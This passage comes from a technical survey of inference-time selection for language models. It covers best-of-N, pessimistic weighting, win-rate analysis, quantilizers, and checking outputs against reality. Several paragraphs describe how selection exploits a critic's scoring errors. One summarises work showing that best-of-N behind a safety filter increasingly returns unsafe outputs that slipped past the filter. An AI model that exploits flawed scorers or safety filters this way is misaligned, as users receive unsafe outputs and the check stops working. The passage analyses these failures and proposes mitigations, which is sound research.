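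In the running example with $\beta = 0.1$, $\lambda$ is about 0.31. Correct answers get a weight of 4.9, flawed ones 5.9 and other wrong ones 0, so the selected answer is correct 97% of the time. The flawed answers' higher score gives them only about a fifth more weight than correct answers. With exponential sampling and a multiplier of 50, flawed answers got about 148 times as much weight as correct ones.

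With a suitable $\beta$, the method achieves the optimal rate, $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, once it has enough samples. Drawing more samples can reduce quality that was above the guaranteed level, but can't push it below that level. The suitable $\beta$ depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon$, which are usually unknown, so $\beta$ still needs tuning.

Huang and colleagues tested the pessimistic method with external reward models on maths and science questions. They chose the best $\beta$ for it and compared it with best-of-N at a fixed $N$ of 8,192. On grade-school maths with the weakest reward model, best-of-N lowered the policy's accuracy by 5.6%, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With three stronger reward models, both methods raised accuracy by similar amounts. Many of the differences across the experiments weren't statistically significant, and the comparison favoured the pessimistic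 method because only that method was tuned.

The theory applies to scores from any source, including a policy's own critic. Training the critic to minimize squared error on the policy's outputs directly reduces $\varepsilon^2$.

### Best-of-N under win rate

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about best-of-N by measuring success differently. It uses the *win rate*, the chance that the selected output is better than a fresh sample from the policy, with ties counting half. It measures the scorer's error by how often the scorer misranks two samples from the policy. Under these definitions, the paper proves that best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ has the best possible guarantee, up to a logarithmic factor.

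The results differ because the win rate ignores how much better or worse an output is. In the cases where Huang and colleagues prove best-of-N suboptimal, a few rare outputs have a large effect on the average reward but little effect on the win rate. Win rate suits a chatbot whose developers only know which of two replies people prefer. It is a poor measure for a robot that occasionally breaks something, because it counts breakage the same as a slightly clumsy movement.

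The result is also of little use for a typical maths critic. Two correct answers are tied, but a critic with continuous scores nearly always ranks one above the other, which counts as half an error. Even a critic that ranks every correct answer above every wrong one therefore has an error of at least 0.25. Because the bound multiplies this error by $N$, it soon becomes meaningless as $N$ grows. Converting the scores to a yes/no verdict, as RFPO does, would avoid this problem.

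When quality is measured by win rate, best-of-N can still get worse at large $N$. Sriraman and Block propose a regularized version that draws $N$ samples, keeps the top $N/M$, and returns one of them at random. This is a quantilizer with $q = 1/M$. The bound multiplies the scorer's errors by $M$ instead of $N$, so drawing more samples doesn't weaken the guarantee. They also show that Huang and colleagues' method can be arbitrarily worse than this one in win rate. The paper is theoretical, and $M$ still needs tuning. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain dominant wherever quality doesn't have to keep up as $N$ grows.

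### Checking the chosen output

All of these methods are limited by the information in the critic's scores. Checking an answer against reality, such as by running a program's tests, adds new information. In the running example, best-of-64 is right 73% of the time. If we check the winner and move to the second-highest-scoring answer when the winner fails, accuracy rises to 96%, with an average of 1.27 checks per problem. Allowing a third check raises accuracy to 99.6%.

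Calibration instead requires a single round of checks. An engineer could run best-of-N with 1, 4, 16 and 64 candidates on 400 problems and check the winners. Using the same samples for all four sizes takes about 1,300 checks rather than 1,600, because the winner is sometimes the same at different sizes. Checking the answers to about 1,000 problems in use would take as many checks. Calibration therefore takes less checking for a system that will answer many more problems than that, but in the example the best it could achieve with best-of-N is 90%.

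Fewer labels are enough for a rough forecast. Hu and Tang scored the first and current instructions on 64 fresh questions, which took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the loop's budget. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. They estimate that measuring gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

If the check comes from another learned model, selection can exploit that model's errors as well. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies systems that discard outputs a safety filter rejects and return the highest-scoring remaining output. If 1% of the policy's outputs are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe output, such a system returns an unsafe output 63% of the time with 100 candidates and 99% of the time with 500. Choosing at random from the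 top tenth of the accepted outputs would limit the increase in unsafe outputs to a factor of ten, but it can't correct the filter's mistakes.

### Which remedy to apply first

If the system can check outputs with little time or compute, it should do so before using them, because checking corrects individual mistakes whatever their cause. Outputs that fail the check also provide data for refitting the critic.

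If outcomes are available only for a test set, the calibration described above is the best starting point. With 400 problems, each measured accuracy has a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points. The engineer can use these results to choose $N$, then measure accuracy on fresh problems to get an unbiased estimate. If accuracy with 64 candidates is no better than with one, the critic can't rank that many answers, and shrinking all its scores by the same factor won't help.

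If accuracy rises and then falls, the next step is to try choosing from the highest-scoring fraction of answers, or weighted voting if the answers can be compared. It also helps to read the wrong answers with the highest scores. If they are unusually short, a length correction or a cap on scores may help. A disagreement penalty is worth adding only if several critics disagree more about those answers than about correct ones.

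Without outcome data, an engineer can only limit how far selection moves the policy. Suppose a serious fault occurs once in 100,000 ordinary samples, and a rate of once in 1,000 answers is tolerable. Then best-of-N stays within that limit up to $N = 100$, and a quantilizer can use any number of samples as long as it chooses from at least the top 1%. This calculation still requires an estimate of how often the fault occurs.
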